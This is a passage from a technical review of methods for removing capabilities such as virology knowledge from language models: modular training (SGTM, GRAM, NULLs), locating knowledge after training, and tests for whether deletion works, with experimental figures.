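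In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues attributed part of this damage to where the mask was applied. Cloud and colleagues had masked the signal at the neurons' activations, the numbers aᵢ that measure how strongly each neuron responds. Masking the signal there has two side effects.

First, masking a neuron's gradient signal distorts the signal for everything earlier in the network. Suppose that h feeds into one module neuron and one shared neuron. Raising h would increase the loss at a rate of 3 through the module neuron and reduce it at a rate of 4 through the shared neuron. The true gradient is −1, so training should raise h. If the mask blocks the shared neuron's signal, the computed gradient is 3, and training lowers h instead. Every weight that influences h then gets an update in the wrong direction.

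The second side effect is that the shared neurons still learn something from target text. A feed-forward layer outputs the sum of aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is how strongly neuron i responds and vᵢ is the list of numbers it contributes. The mask stops target text from changing the weights that determine aᵢ. But the training signal for vᵢ comes directly from the layer's output, bypassing the mask, so a shared neuron can still learn what to contribute when it responds to virology text.

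Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems by masking the gradients of the parameters. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes the whole gradient in the ordinary way and sets the entries for the shared weights to zero just before the update. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Whole network | Gradient for shared weights set to 0 | Module only |
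| Labelled as general | Module set to 0 | Ordinary | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | Ordinary | Both |

The developer removes the capability by setting the module's parameters to 0. The shared weights were already trained to work without the module on the text labelled as general, so the model needs less repair than after Expand, Route, Ablate.

Only a small part of the general text needs this treatment. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology articles (3.7 percent of the tokens) as the target data. They labelled 10 percent of the remaining text as general and left the rest unlabelled. Training on any biology in the unlabelled articles can therefore update the module. A later section examines how much of that biology is stored there.

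On the same task, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with the older form of gradient routing. A model trained with the older form finished with losses that a model trained without the biology articles had reached after about 20 percent of its training. They also tried masking fewer parameters, which improved performance on general text but gave a worse trade-off between keeping general knowledge and removing biology.

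To measure how much SGTM worsens a model's performance on other subjects, the researchers trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to training compute. After removal, the SGTM model's loss on general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less compute (the paper also gives this penalty as 6 percent). The compute penalty was 38 percent on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which overlap with biology. On those subjects, the penalty was 7 percent when only the biology articles were filtered out of the training data, and 67 percent when articles on the neighbouring subjects were filtered out too.

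For access control, the bigger problem is that the model was poor at biology even with the module on. An ordinary model would have matched its performance in biology with 85 percent less compute, so a vetted laboratory would have little use for the model with the module. The module consisted of one attention head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 4,096 in each layer, and training on the labelled biology articles updated only the module, not the shared weights.

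In a looser version, Shilov and colleagues enlarged the module to 256 neurons per layer and let biology text update the input vectors for tokens and the output weights of the feed-forward layers. The biology penalty with the module on fell from 85 to 30 percent. But removal became less complete, as the penalty after deletion fell from 99 to 88 percent.

### GRAM

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published GRAM, a method designed for developers who need both versions of the model to work well. The program switches each layer's extra groups of neurons on or off according to the batch's label, so GRAM needs no learned router.

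- On a virology batch, the shared part and the virology module are on. The module always learns. The shared weights learn with a fixed probability and otherwise stay frozen.
- On a general batch, the shared part is on and always learns. With another fixed probability, the program also switches on one module at random, which then learns too.
- On an unlabelled batch, everything is on and everything learns.

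To remove a subject, the developer sets its switch to 0 or deletes the module.

The two probabilities control a trade-off between performance on the target topics and how much deleting a module removes. Roland and colleagues measured this on the children's stories. When target text never updated the shared weights, the compute ratio was 0.88 on topics with their modules on and 0.69 with them off. When target text always updated the shared weights, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89, so the model was better at the target topics but deleting a module removed less. Performance on general stories also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97, because the shared weights learned something useful from the target text. Roland and colleagues therefore chose looser settings for their 800-million-parameter run.

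The program switches on random modules during training because a module that has never processed general text can disrupt the model's predictions on such text when it is on. Without random modules during training, the compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. When the program switched on a random module for 40 to 80 percent of general batches, both ratios were around 0.93. When it did so for every general batch, the shared weights came to depend on having some module on, and the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79.

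The optimiser, the part of a training program that turns gradients into updates, can change a weight even when a mask has set its current gradient to 0. The common optimiser AdamW, for example, uses running averages of past gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Freezing a weight properly therefore means skipping its update altogether. GRAM can do this because it uses a separate optimiser for each module and another for the shared weights.

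The other is gradient accumulation, in which the program processes a batch too large for memory in pieces and adds up the gradients before it makes an update. If some pieces contain virology text and others general text, gradients from the wrong pieces can end up in a module's sum, and the program can't separate them afterwards. Roland and colleagues wrote a version that freezes the right parameters for each piece. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, this raised the compute ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 on subjects whose modules were on and left it at about 0.7 on subjects whose modules were off. The 800-million-parameter run did not have this fix, so Roland and colleagues oversampled its target text to compensate.

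GRAM used no more training compute than an ordinary run in these comparisons, because Roland and colleagues adjusted the amount of training text to keep the totals equal. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five versions they compared would have taken five times as much compute. Four modules add about 197 million parameters to the 800-million-parameter model, though a user who needs only virology runs only one of them. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues used up to 20 modules, and the compute ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88. They warn that using GRAM in production would take significant engineering work.

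### NULLs

Giving each subject its own group of neurons is practical for 20 subjects but not for six million. Ghosal and colleagues' June 2026 method, NULLs (natively unlearnable large language models), solves this problem by letting the modules overlap.

In the Wikipedia model, a pseudo-random number generator uses an article's title to pick 100 neurons from each layer's pool of 8,000, and the same title always gives the same neurons. During the forward pass, the program multiplies the other 7,900 by 0 and leaves the shared neurons on. The backward pass needs no mask, because a neuron multiplied by 0 receives no learning signal.

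Each article uses 1/80 of the pool, so two articles share on average

100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 neurons per layer

In any layer, about 28 percent of article pairs share no pool neurons. There are roughly 10²³² ways to choose 100 neurons from 8,000, so the generator will not run out of distinct sets. Giving each article its own 100 neurons would have required 600 million neurons per layer.

Unlike SGTM and GRAM, NULLs lets every text update the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues argue that facts specific to one article still end up in that article's own neurons. Training on the article gives both groups the same learning signal, but every other article also updates the shared neurons and partly overwrites what they have learned, while only about one article in 80 updates any given pool neuron. The article's own neurons therefore learn its specific facts first. Once they predict those facts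 well, the loss on them is close to zero, and the shared neurons receive little further signal to learn them. Facts that many articles repeat stay in the shared neurons because each repetition reinforces them there.

Training tends to work this way, but the program does not enforce it. Ghosal and colleagues saw slightly more leakage into the shared neurons when they made the pool smaller, so that the neurons assigned to different articles overlapped more. They also trained their main model on Wikipedia seven times over, so each article's own neurons could learn from it repeatedly.

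When a user enters a prompt, a program compares it with a numerical summary of each article and switches on the neurons for the closest match. A developer can disable an article by taking it off the list, and the program then picks the next-closest one. This doesn't change the weights, so anyone with the weights and the generator can switch the article back on by entering its title.

Permanently zeroing one article's neurons removes only about 1.25 percent of any other article's neurons, but the losses accumulate. Each removal leaves 79/80 of the remaining pool, so about half of the original pool is left after 55 removals. With these settings, permanent deletion is practical for a handful of articles but not for a steady stream of takedown requests.

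The NULLs model performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size, averaging 56.0 percent on four standard benchmarks compared with 55.5 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Developers don't have to decide in advance which text is dangerous, but they do have to define the sources before training, and a later removal request has to match one of those sources. Information about virology is spread over thousands of Wikipedia articles, so removing it would require sources defined by topic. Ghosal and colleagues tried this in a second model by sorting web text into 5,000 clusters of related documents and treating the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster.

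Neither GRAM nor NULLs has yet gone through the fine-tuning that turns a language model into an assistant. This could weaken the separation, and Roland and colleagues, like Ghosal and colleagues, list it as a question for future work.

### Experts trained apart and facts stored outside

Some methods separate target data from the shared weights more strictly but lose some shared learning. In FlexOlmo, the public part of the model stays frozen while the data owners train their experts, so private text can't influence that part directly or through another expert. GRAM can't guarantee this because it trains its shared weights and modules at the same time. However, one owner's expert in FlexOlmo can't build on another's, and Tiwari and colleagues' separate adapters have the same limitation.

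Limited-memory language models keep facts out of the network altogether. The method in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* begins by rewriting the training text. GPT-4o marked up the facts in 1,000 documents, a second model discarded the worst tenth of the markings, and a third model learned from the rest and marked up a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. A rewritten sentence looks like this:

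Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The model then trains on this text with the loss

L = −sum over all t of mₜ × log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where xₜ is the token at position t. The mask mₜ is 0 for the date inside the brackets and 1 for nearly everything else. The model therefore learns to write the query "Napoleon, Birth Date" but not to answer it. The second copy of the date does count towards the loss, but by then the model can simply copy it from the brackets.

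When the finished model writes a query, it pauses while a program searches the database and inserts the answer. The search accepts approximate matches, so after a developer deletes an entry, a query for it may return a similar one. This helps explain how Raeesi and Roed still obtained deleted answers.

In tests on models of 124 to 382 million parameters, looking facts up lowered perplexity by about 2 on average, and language understanding stayed at the level of ordinary models. The main extra computation comes before training, when a model with 8 billion parameters marks up the whole corpus. That model is about 20 times the size of the largest model trained on the corpus. The method also works only for facts that fit into a database entry, which excludes skills such as planning an experiment.

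The table below compares the methods. Their costs come from different models and different measures, so they can't be ranked directly.

| Method | Number of modules | Is learning shared? | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix layers | One per domain | Only outside the feed-forward layers | Domain of every text | Compute ratio of 0.25 on general stories when the domains are very unequal in size |
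| Adapters on a filtered base | One per subject; 4 tested | Adapters build on the base, but the base learns nothing from target text | All target text, to keep it out of the base | Adapters work worse in combination |
| Gradient routing (Expand, Route, Ablate) | 1 tested | Yes | Some target stories or tokens | Worse general performance; repair after deletion |
| SGTM | 1 tested | Yes, but labelled target text teaches only the module | Some target and some general text | About 5 to 6 percent of compute on general knowledge; 85 percent on biology with the module on |
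| GRAM | 20 tested | Yes, to an adjustable degree | Subject of each batch; some can be missing | No extra training compute; about 25 percent more stored parameters for four modules |
| NULLs | About 6 million | Yes | Source of every text | No measurable loss on four benchmarks; permanent deletions use up the pool |
| FlexOlmo | One per data owner | Experts build on the public part but not on each other | Owner of every text | No learning across owners |
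| Limited-memory models | 54.6 million database entries | Yes, for everything except the stored facts | Every fact marked up in the text | Marking up the whole corpus; a database search for each fact |

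## Can the right parameters be found after ordinary training?

Most models in use went through ordinary training and have no modules. If interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their outputs, could find the weights responsible for virology knowledge in a finished model, a developer could delete those weights instead of building a module. Proud and Fram's attempts at this did not clearly help. Other researchers have tested the idea more directly by writing invented facts into weights they chose and checking whether unlearning methods change those weights.

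### Tracing, attribution and masks

Causal tracing, which comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), looks for the points in a network where its activity carries a given fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". A model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then run the noised prompt again, but at one token position they overwrite a few neighbouring layers' outputs with the values from the clean run. The tracing effect is the amount of probability that comes back:

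tracing effect = p(Seattle | noised prompt, some values restored) − p(Seattle | noised prompt)

Repeating this for every position and layer gives a map of where the fact passes through.

Gradient attribution takes less compute. A neuron's gradient estimates how much the answer would change if the neuron's output increased slightly. Because one gradient describes only a tiny change, some methods add up gradients over many small steps. *SIMU* (2025) describes using such sums to find the neurons that contribute most to remembering the target data. The unlearning methods WAGLE and MemFlex also use attribution or gradients to choose which weights to edit.

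A learned mask attaches an adjustable number between 0 and 1 to each part of the network. Training pushes as many of these numbers as possible to 0 while the model keeps doing the task, and the method selects the parts that stay on. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, doubt that such masks reveal how the network works. Suppose one part adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3. Switching off both leaves the score unchanged, so the mask may drop both even though the model uses them.

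These methods don't always agree. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the gradient maps were scattered and showed neither of the two patterns that tracing had found. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports close agreement in two models of a different type, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 between gradient attribution and tracing.

Even perfect agreement between methods would not show that they are right. Nobody knows the true location in an ordinary model, so researchers can only grade one method against another's answer. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is circular, because it measures only whether the two methods agree.

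### Splitting weights into components

The methods above mostly search among layers, heads and neurons, but a capability may not line up with any of these. Parameter decomposition instead splits each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term responds to one pattern in the layer's input (v) and adds one fixed pattern to its output (u), and Δ is the remainder. Researchers can delete a component by subtracting its term. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach on small artificial networks, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation it requires. Bushnaq and colleagues then applied it to a whole language model with 67 million parameters.

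It is easy to make a decomposition that reproduces the model's outputs but explains nothing, for example by inventing a separate component for every training text. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that only a few components matter on any input, and that removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. During training, a program searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded components whose removal changes the output most, and the output must stay the same even when those are removed.

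Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with 9,972 components in use, of which about 205 matter for a typical token. Keeping only the components that mattered raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The decomposition was also fragile, because removing components that the method had judged irrelevant could severely damage the output. When they searched for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, with 0 for identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. They doubt, however, that complete robustness to such a search is necessary or even desirable.

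They also edited one component by hand so that the model would finish emoticons with an "o". A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects, even though the task they had picked seemed to involve few components.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) came closer to removing a capability. It decomposes only the computation that handles chosen target text and leaves everything else in Δ. For CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, this took about 7 percent as much computation as the full decomposition and gave 1,638 components. Many of these also help with other text, so deleting them all was not an option. Some were specific to CSS, and deleting one of those made CSS predictions worse without affecting other languages, though this is still far from removing CSS as a whole.

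The method worked best on memorised phrases. Python programmers often write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted the components that produce the endings "np" and "pd" and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. They also made the model write "pd" after numpy and "np" after pandas by swapping the outputs of a few components, although the decomposition had not been trained to allow such swaps.

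They warn that short memorised phrases are an easy target. Networks also sometimes have several mechanisms for one task, and a decomposition that needs only one of them can leave the others in Δ. For dual-use knowledge this would be a serious failure, because the model could still use those mechanisms after the deletion.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a more scalable decomposition and includes a useful control, which compares the effect of deleting chosen components with the effect of deleting the same number at random.

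### Does knowing the location help?

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Their main editing method, ROME, changes one feed-forward matrix to make the model state something false, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. At the layer where people normally apply ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

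Hase and colleagues also tested erasing a fact, which might seem more likely than replacing one to depend on where the fact is. Across this, three other kinds of edit and three other editing methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the network builds up in others. Tracing may still correctly identify where the network's activity carries a fact, even if that isn't the best place to intervene. Their result also means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored, because the fact can disappear from the model's answers while the weights that stored it stay the same.

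In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning, using facts about invented authors and models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They let unlearning change only a tenth of the neurons' output lists (the vᵢ in the feed-forward sum) and scored how well each run removed the target facts while keeping the rest. Random choices scored higher on both models than the three localisation methods, which included WAGLE and MemFlex. Random choices scored 0.529 on one model and 0.582 on the other, while the localisation methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525 on the first and between 0.508 and 0.542 on the second.

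To test whether those methods had simply picked the wrong neurons, Lee and colleagues trained the target facts into a random tenth of the lists and froze everything else, so they knew where the facts were stored. They then ran four unlearning methods on either that tenth or a different random tenth. The two locations gave statistically indistinguishable results for every method and both models.

However, when unlearning was confined to the wrong tenth, the weights that had learned the facts did not change. Presumably they still held the facts, and other weights had learned to cancel or override them. The score could not detect this because it depended only on the model's outputs. A better test would try to recover the facts.

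### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues ran such a test in July 2026. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and used gradient masks so that each group's data could update only its own 5 percent of the eligible weights. Each group's weights were scattered individually at random through the network. Ordinary text updated all the weights. With 1 or 2 percent per group, the models did not memorise the data well enough to be useful.

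The test covers email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each type of data, an unlearning method must remove the entries of 100 people from three of the groups without affecting the entries of 100 people from the other three.

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues give every weight a score, such as how much it changed during unlearning, and count any weight above a threshold as edited. A ROC curve plots the share of weights in the true location that count as edited against the share of other weights that do, as the threshold falls. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the true location scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and random editing would give 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues computed several kinds of score, including one for whether unlearning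 reversed the change that the personal data had caused, and reported the most favourable one for each method.

The experiment compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, a simple method that is given the true location and may change only the weights there. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Which weights it changes | Area under the ROC curve | Share of each removed address still reproduced |
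|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Feed-forward layers suggested by causal tracing | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | Parts selected by gradients | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | No chosen location | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | The true location only | 0.915 | 1.6% |

The areas were almost the same for the other types of data and for the larger model. OracleGrad's 0.915 is mostly a result of its design, so 0.515 is more informative. SimNPO removed most of the data from the model's answers while editing the right weights barely more than the wrong ones. In the larger model, it also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5.

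The test puts AlphaEdit and MemFlex at a disadvantage because they choose whole parts of the network. Since the true location is scattered at random, every large part contains about the same share of it, and choosing one part over another can't raise the area much above 0.5. Measuring precision only within the parts they edited did not raise their scores. But the test doesn't measure how well these methods would find knowledge concentrated in a few layers or heads.

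Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the removed data. They fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about other invented people, prompted it 200 times, and counted how many of the 100 people had their data revealed at least once. For email addresses, the AlphaEdit and MemFlex models revealed a large share, the SimNPO model revealed some, and the OracleGrad model revealed the fewest. AlphaEdit's result hardly counts as recovery, because its model was still reproducing most of each address before this fine-tuning.

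Knowing the location was not always an advantage. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad. With MemFlex, normally one of the weaker methods, the 7-billion-parameter model revealed no phone numbers. The attack generally extracted less from that model than from the smaller one, and Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether more information had really been removed or the attack was too weak.

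The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the location, because OracleGrad is given the location and uses a different training objective from the other methods. Lee and colleagues ran the right control, using the same method on a random region of equal size, but they did not try to make the facts resurface. Nobody has yet combined that control with LACUNA's attack, so the evidence that precise editing removes knowledge more durably is only suggestive.

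Both experiments also depend on facts that the researchers had confined to known weights, and ordinary training may leave no comparable location to find. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to specific parameters from the start.

### Specialisation without a built-in module

Ordinary training produces some specialised parts. *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) reviews studies that found attention heads for retrieving information from long texts and for handling the numbers in arithmetic. In another study it cites, deleting a few heads made the model much worse at one task but had little effect on unrelated ones.

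Feed-forward layers contain similar examples. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found neurons' output vectors that correspond to particular concepts by checking which words each vector makes more likely. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly deleting them removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning is more precise when researchers identify the mechanism behind a capability before editing the parts that carry it out.

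Nguyen and colleagues looked for heads whose removal improves a task. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, they tested each head separately, shortlisted ten and tried every combination of up to three. They chose the heads using one set of questions and measured the effect on another. Accuracy rose for all twelve pairs of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where one model went from 70.4 to 83.5 percent, but nine of the twelve gains were below 3 percentage points.

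They also proved, for a much simplified attention model, that ordinary training can produce such heads. In that model, two tasks need opposite treatment of the same input, and training concentrates the conflict in one head. Deleting that head helps one task and harms the other. Localised structure can therefore arise without anyone imposing it, though the real models' gains may have a different cause, and a head that interferes with arithmetic is not a place where arithmetic is stored.

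In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) assume that a capability is spread across many layers. They train a LoRA adapter until a 1-billion-parameter model can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones on a chosen task, while a penalty limits the adapter's effect on ordinary text. They treat the size of the adapter in each layer as a measure of how strongly that layer encodes the capability, and report removing target capabilities while preserving others.

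But the adapter's size shows where a small change can spoil the answers, and Hase and colleagues found that the knowledge may be elsewhere. Fu and colleagues measured accuracy on the target task, accuracy on other tasks and perplexity on general text, none of which shows whether the capability would return after fine-tuning. Their published loss also keeps falling after right and wrong answers become equally likely, so training could continue until the model gives wrong answers a higher probability than right ones. The model could do this reliably only if it still distinguished the two.

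*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) ranks the parts of models from three families by their causal effect on hazardous knowledge and edits those near the top. As evidence that the knowledge is concentrated, it compares the top-ranked parts' share of the total effect with the share they would have if the effect were spread evenly. This is weak evidence, because the top-ranked parts will always have more than an even share unless every part has the same effect.

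How a model was trained also affects how well a developer can remove a capability afterwards. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for between none and all of the training steps. More masking made the models' internal activity on biology more distinct from their activity on other subjects. They then left the biology module in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods that did not use its location. For the same increase in biology loss, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage on other subjects under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. The masking may also have changed other properties of the models, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

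## Does deleting the module remove the capability and nothing else?

The developer of a built-in module knows which weights to delete, but interpreting the result is harder. If the loss on virology text rises after the deletion, the model may have lost its knowledge of virology. But the deletion may instead have damaged the whole network, or made the model assign extremely low probability to a few technical words.

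### A fair deletion test

The test needs at least four loss measurements, on target text and on general text, each before and after the deletion. Cloud and colleagues had to repair their virology model after the deletion before they could see an effect specific to biology. After 32 steps of repair on general web text, they made the test harder by fine-tuning the model for 20 steps on two biology texts. The loss on biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on general text was only 0.032 higher. The gap between these increases is the evidence that the deletion removed something specific to biology.

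Cloud and colleagues also checked whether the effect was limited to the 20 tokens they had routed to the module. Without those tokens, the increase on biology text was 0.171, almost the same.

After the module is deleted, the model's loss on virology text should match that of a filtered reference model. A lower loss suggests that the shared weights have learned some of the target data, and a higher loss suggests that the deletion has also damaged something else.

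A module-off model can do worse on general text than a filtered model even if the deletion did no damage, because the filtered model uses the training steps it saves to train on more general text. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the two filtered models did as well on general knowledge as ordinary models with about 10 and 15 percent more compute. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared models at points in training where their general losses were equal. At any such point, the model trained with selective gradient masking (SGTM) had a higher biology loss than either filtered model.

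Deleting a different part of the network as a control helps rule out general damage. If deleting the nuclear physics module raised the virology loss as much as deleting the virology module did, the virology module would have no special role in virology. Deleting an equal number of random shared neurons is a less fair control, because the network never had to work without those neurons during training. The experiments with GRAM, Roland and colleagues' method, include the fairer control of deleting other modules, because each configuration that keeps one module on switches off all the others.

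### What replaces the module's output

Researchers who switch off part of a network have to choose what to replace its output with. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the part's average output over many texts, and resampling ablation uses its output on some other text.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all three as different strengths of one intervention. They studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. Suppose that such a neuron has an output of 5 on a true statement and 1 on a false version of it. The midpoint, 3, carries no information about which version the model has read. For any replacement value v, Ahmad and colleagues define the dose as

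λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint and Δ is the neuron's output on the other version minus its output on the current one. For the true statement, Δ is 1 − 5 = −4. Leaving the neuron unchanged (v = 5) gives a dose of 1, setting it to the midpoint (v = 3) gives 0, and setting it to its value on the false statement (v = 1) gives −1. Zero ablation gives 2 × 3 / −4 = −1.5, so it pushes the model further towards "false" than a false statement would. The dose from mean or resampling ablation depends on which texts the researchers use.

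Zero ablation is the test that matters for a module, because a deleted module outputs 0. The other two can help explain a failure. If the module was on throughout training, later layers may depend on its average output, even if that average has nothing to do with virology. Zeroing the module could then make the model worse at predicting soup recipes. If mean ablation didn't, the harm probably came from losing the average output rather than from losing knowledge.

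SGTM and GRAM prevent most of this damage by leaving the module off for part of the general text during training, so the later layers learn to work without it. But the module is always on when the network trains on text labelled as virology. After the module is deleted, the network's loss on such text could be high partly because the network has hardly ever processed it with the module off.

### Logit calibration

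A few extremely improbable words can dominate an average loss. If deleting the module lowers a biology term's probability to one in a billion, the loss on that term is 20.7. Uniform guessing among the 50,257 tokens available to Shilov and colleagues' models would give a loss of 10.8. A model that does worse than guessing is suppressing the word, and a small adjustment might undo the suppression.

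Shilov and colleagues make such an adjustment before they measure the loss. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Logit calibration adds one adjustable number to each token's logit and trains only these 50,257 numbers, to minimise

loss on target text + 100 × loss on general text

The factor of 100 keeps the adjustment from improving predictions on biology while worsening them on other subjects. Because a token gets the same adjustment in every context, calibration can correct how often the model predicts "enzyme" overall, but it can't make the model better at predicting where the word occurs. If the biology loss stays high after calibration, wrong word frequencies don't fully explain it.

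The filtered models received the same calibration, with access to the same biology text, so the comparison was fair. Shilov and colleagues also examined the calibrated losses of individual tokens. The SGTM model had moderately higher losses than the filtered models on many biology tokens, and a few extreme values did not explain its higher average.

### Self-repair

Deletion can also have a smaller effect than expected, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this compensation in an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how much each remaining layer added directly to the score of the model's original answer.

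Replacing an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to add more to the answer's score than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score, so removing a layer that had added 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Other researchers had suggested that dropout is why models learn to compensate.

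Part of the effect may be rescaling. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, for a total length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives the parts lengths of 0.6 and 0.8. If someone deletes the first part, the total length falls to 4 and the second part grows from 0.8 to 1, even though no other component has changed its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributed some self-repair to this rescaling and some to neurons that normally counteract the missing part. It concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

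Ahmad and colleagues disagree. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of a model's true-or-false judgement. They changed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how the contributions of other parts changed. A backup that switches on in an emergency would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. Most contributions instead followed a straight line:

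contribution = constant + γ × λ

Of the 81 neurons and other directions tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they oppose the main neurons' signal in the intact model too. Weakening that signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like repair. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation checked. The 81 were chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

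Self-repair doesn't invalidate a deletion test, because the loss measured after the deletion already includes any compensation by the rest of the network. But it does make the module's own contribution hard to measure. If deleting a virology module has little effect, the module may still have been responsible for most of the model's virology performance before the deletion.

It also makes the shared weights hard to judge while the module is on. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main group of components behind a task and finds that others become important, even though they looked unimportant in the intact model. Shared neurons that have learned some virology might also contribute little until the module is deleted. But they can compensate only with what they have learned, so comparing the remaining model with the filtered reference model should reveal any extra virology they hold.

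### The compute ratio

Losses are hard to compare across subjects and model sizes, since reducing a loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than reducing it from 10 to 9. Roland and colleagues therefore report compute ratios, which compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. To find how much of its training the baseline needed to reach a given loss, they measure its loss on each kind of text about 100 times during training. They then fit a curve to the results, where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are constants:

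L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

Solving for s gives the number of steps that corresponds to any loss L:

s = (A / L)^(1/α) − s₀

Suppose that A is 10, α is 0.1 and s₀ is 0, and that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 3.98. If a module-off model has a loss of 4.20, the baseline reached that loss after (10 / 4.20)^10, or about 5,850, steps, so the compute ratio is 0.59. A loss only 5.5 percent higher is equivalent to losing 41 percent of the training. A model that predicts the text better than the baseline has a ratio above 1.

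A ratio of 0.59 doesn't mean that the model has kept 59 percent of its virology knowledge. A baseline stopped at that point would be worse at general English than the module-off model, which has completed its general training. So if both have the same average loss on virology text, the module-off model is probably worse on the specialist words.

### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM with 26-million-parameter models and about 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) had modules, and the other 44 were general data. To simulate an attacker, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 text samples from each removed topic.

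The table gives compute ratios averaged over three training runs. For the filtered models, a topic counts as kept if its stories were in the training data. In the row for full fine-tuning, each topic has its own complete copy of the base model. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probabilities as evenly as possible on target text.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
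|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
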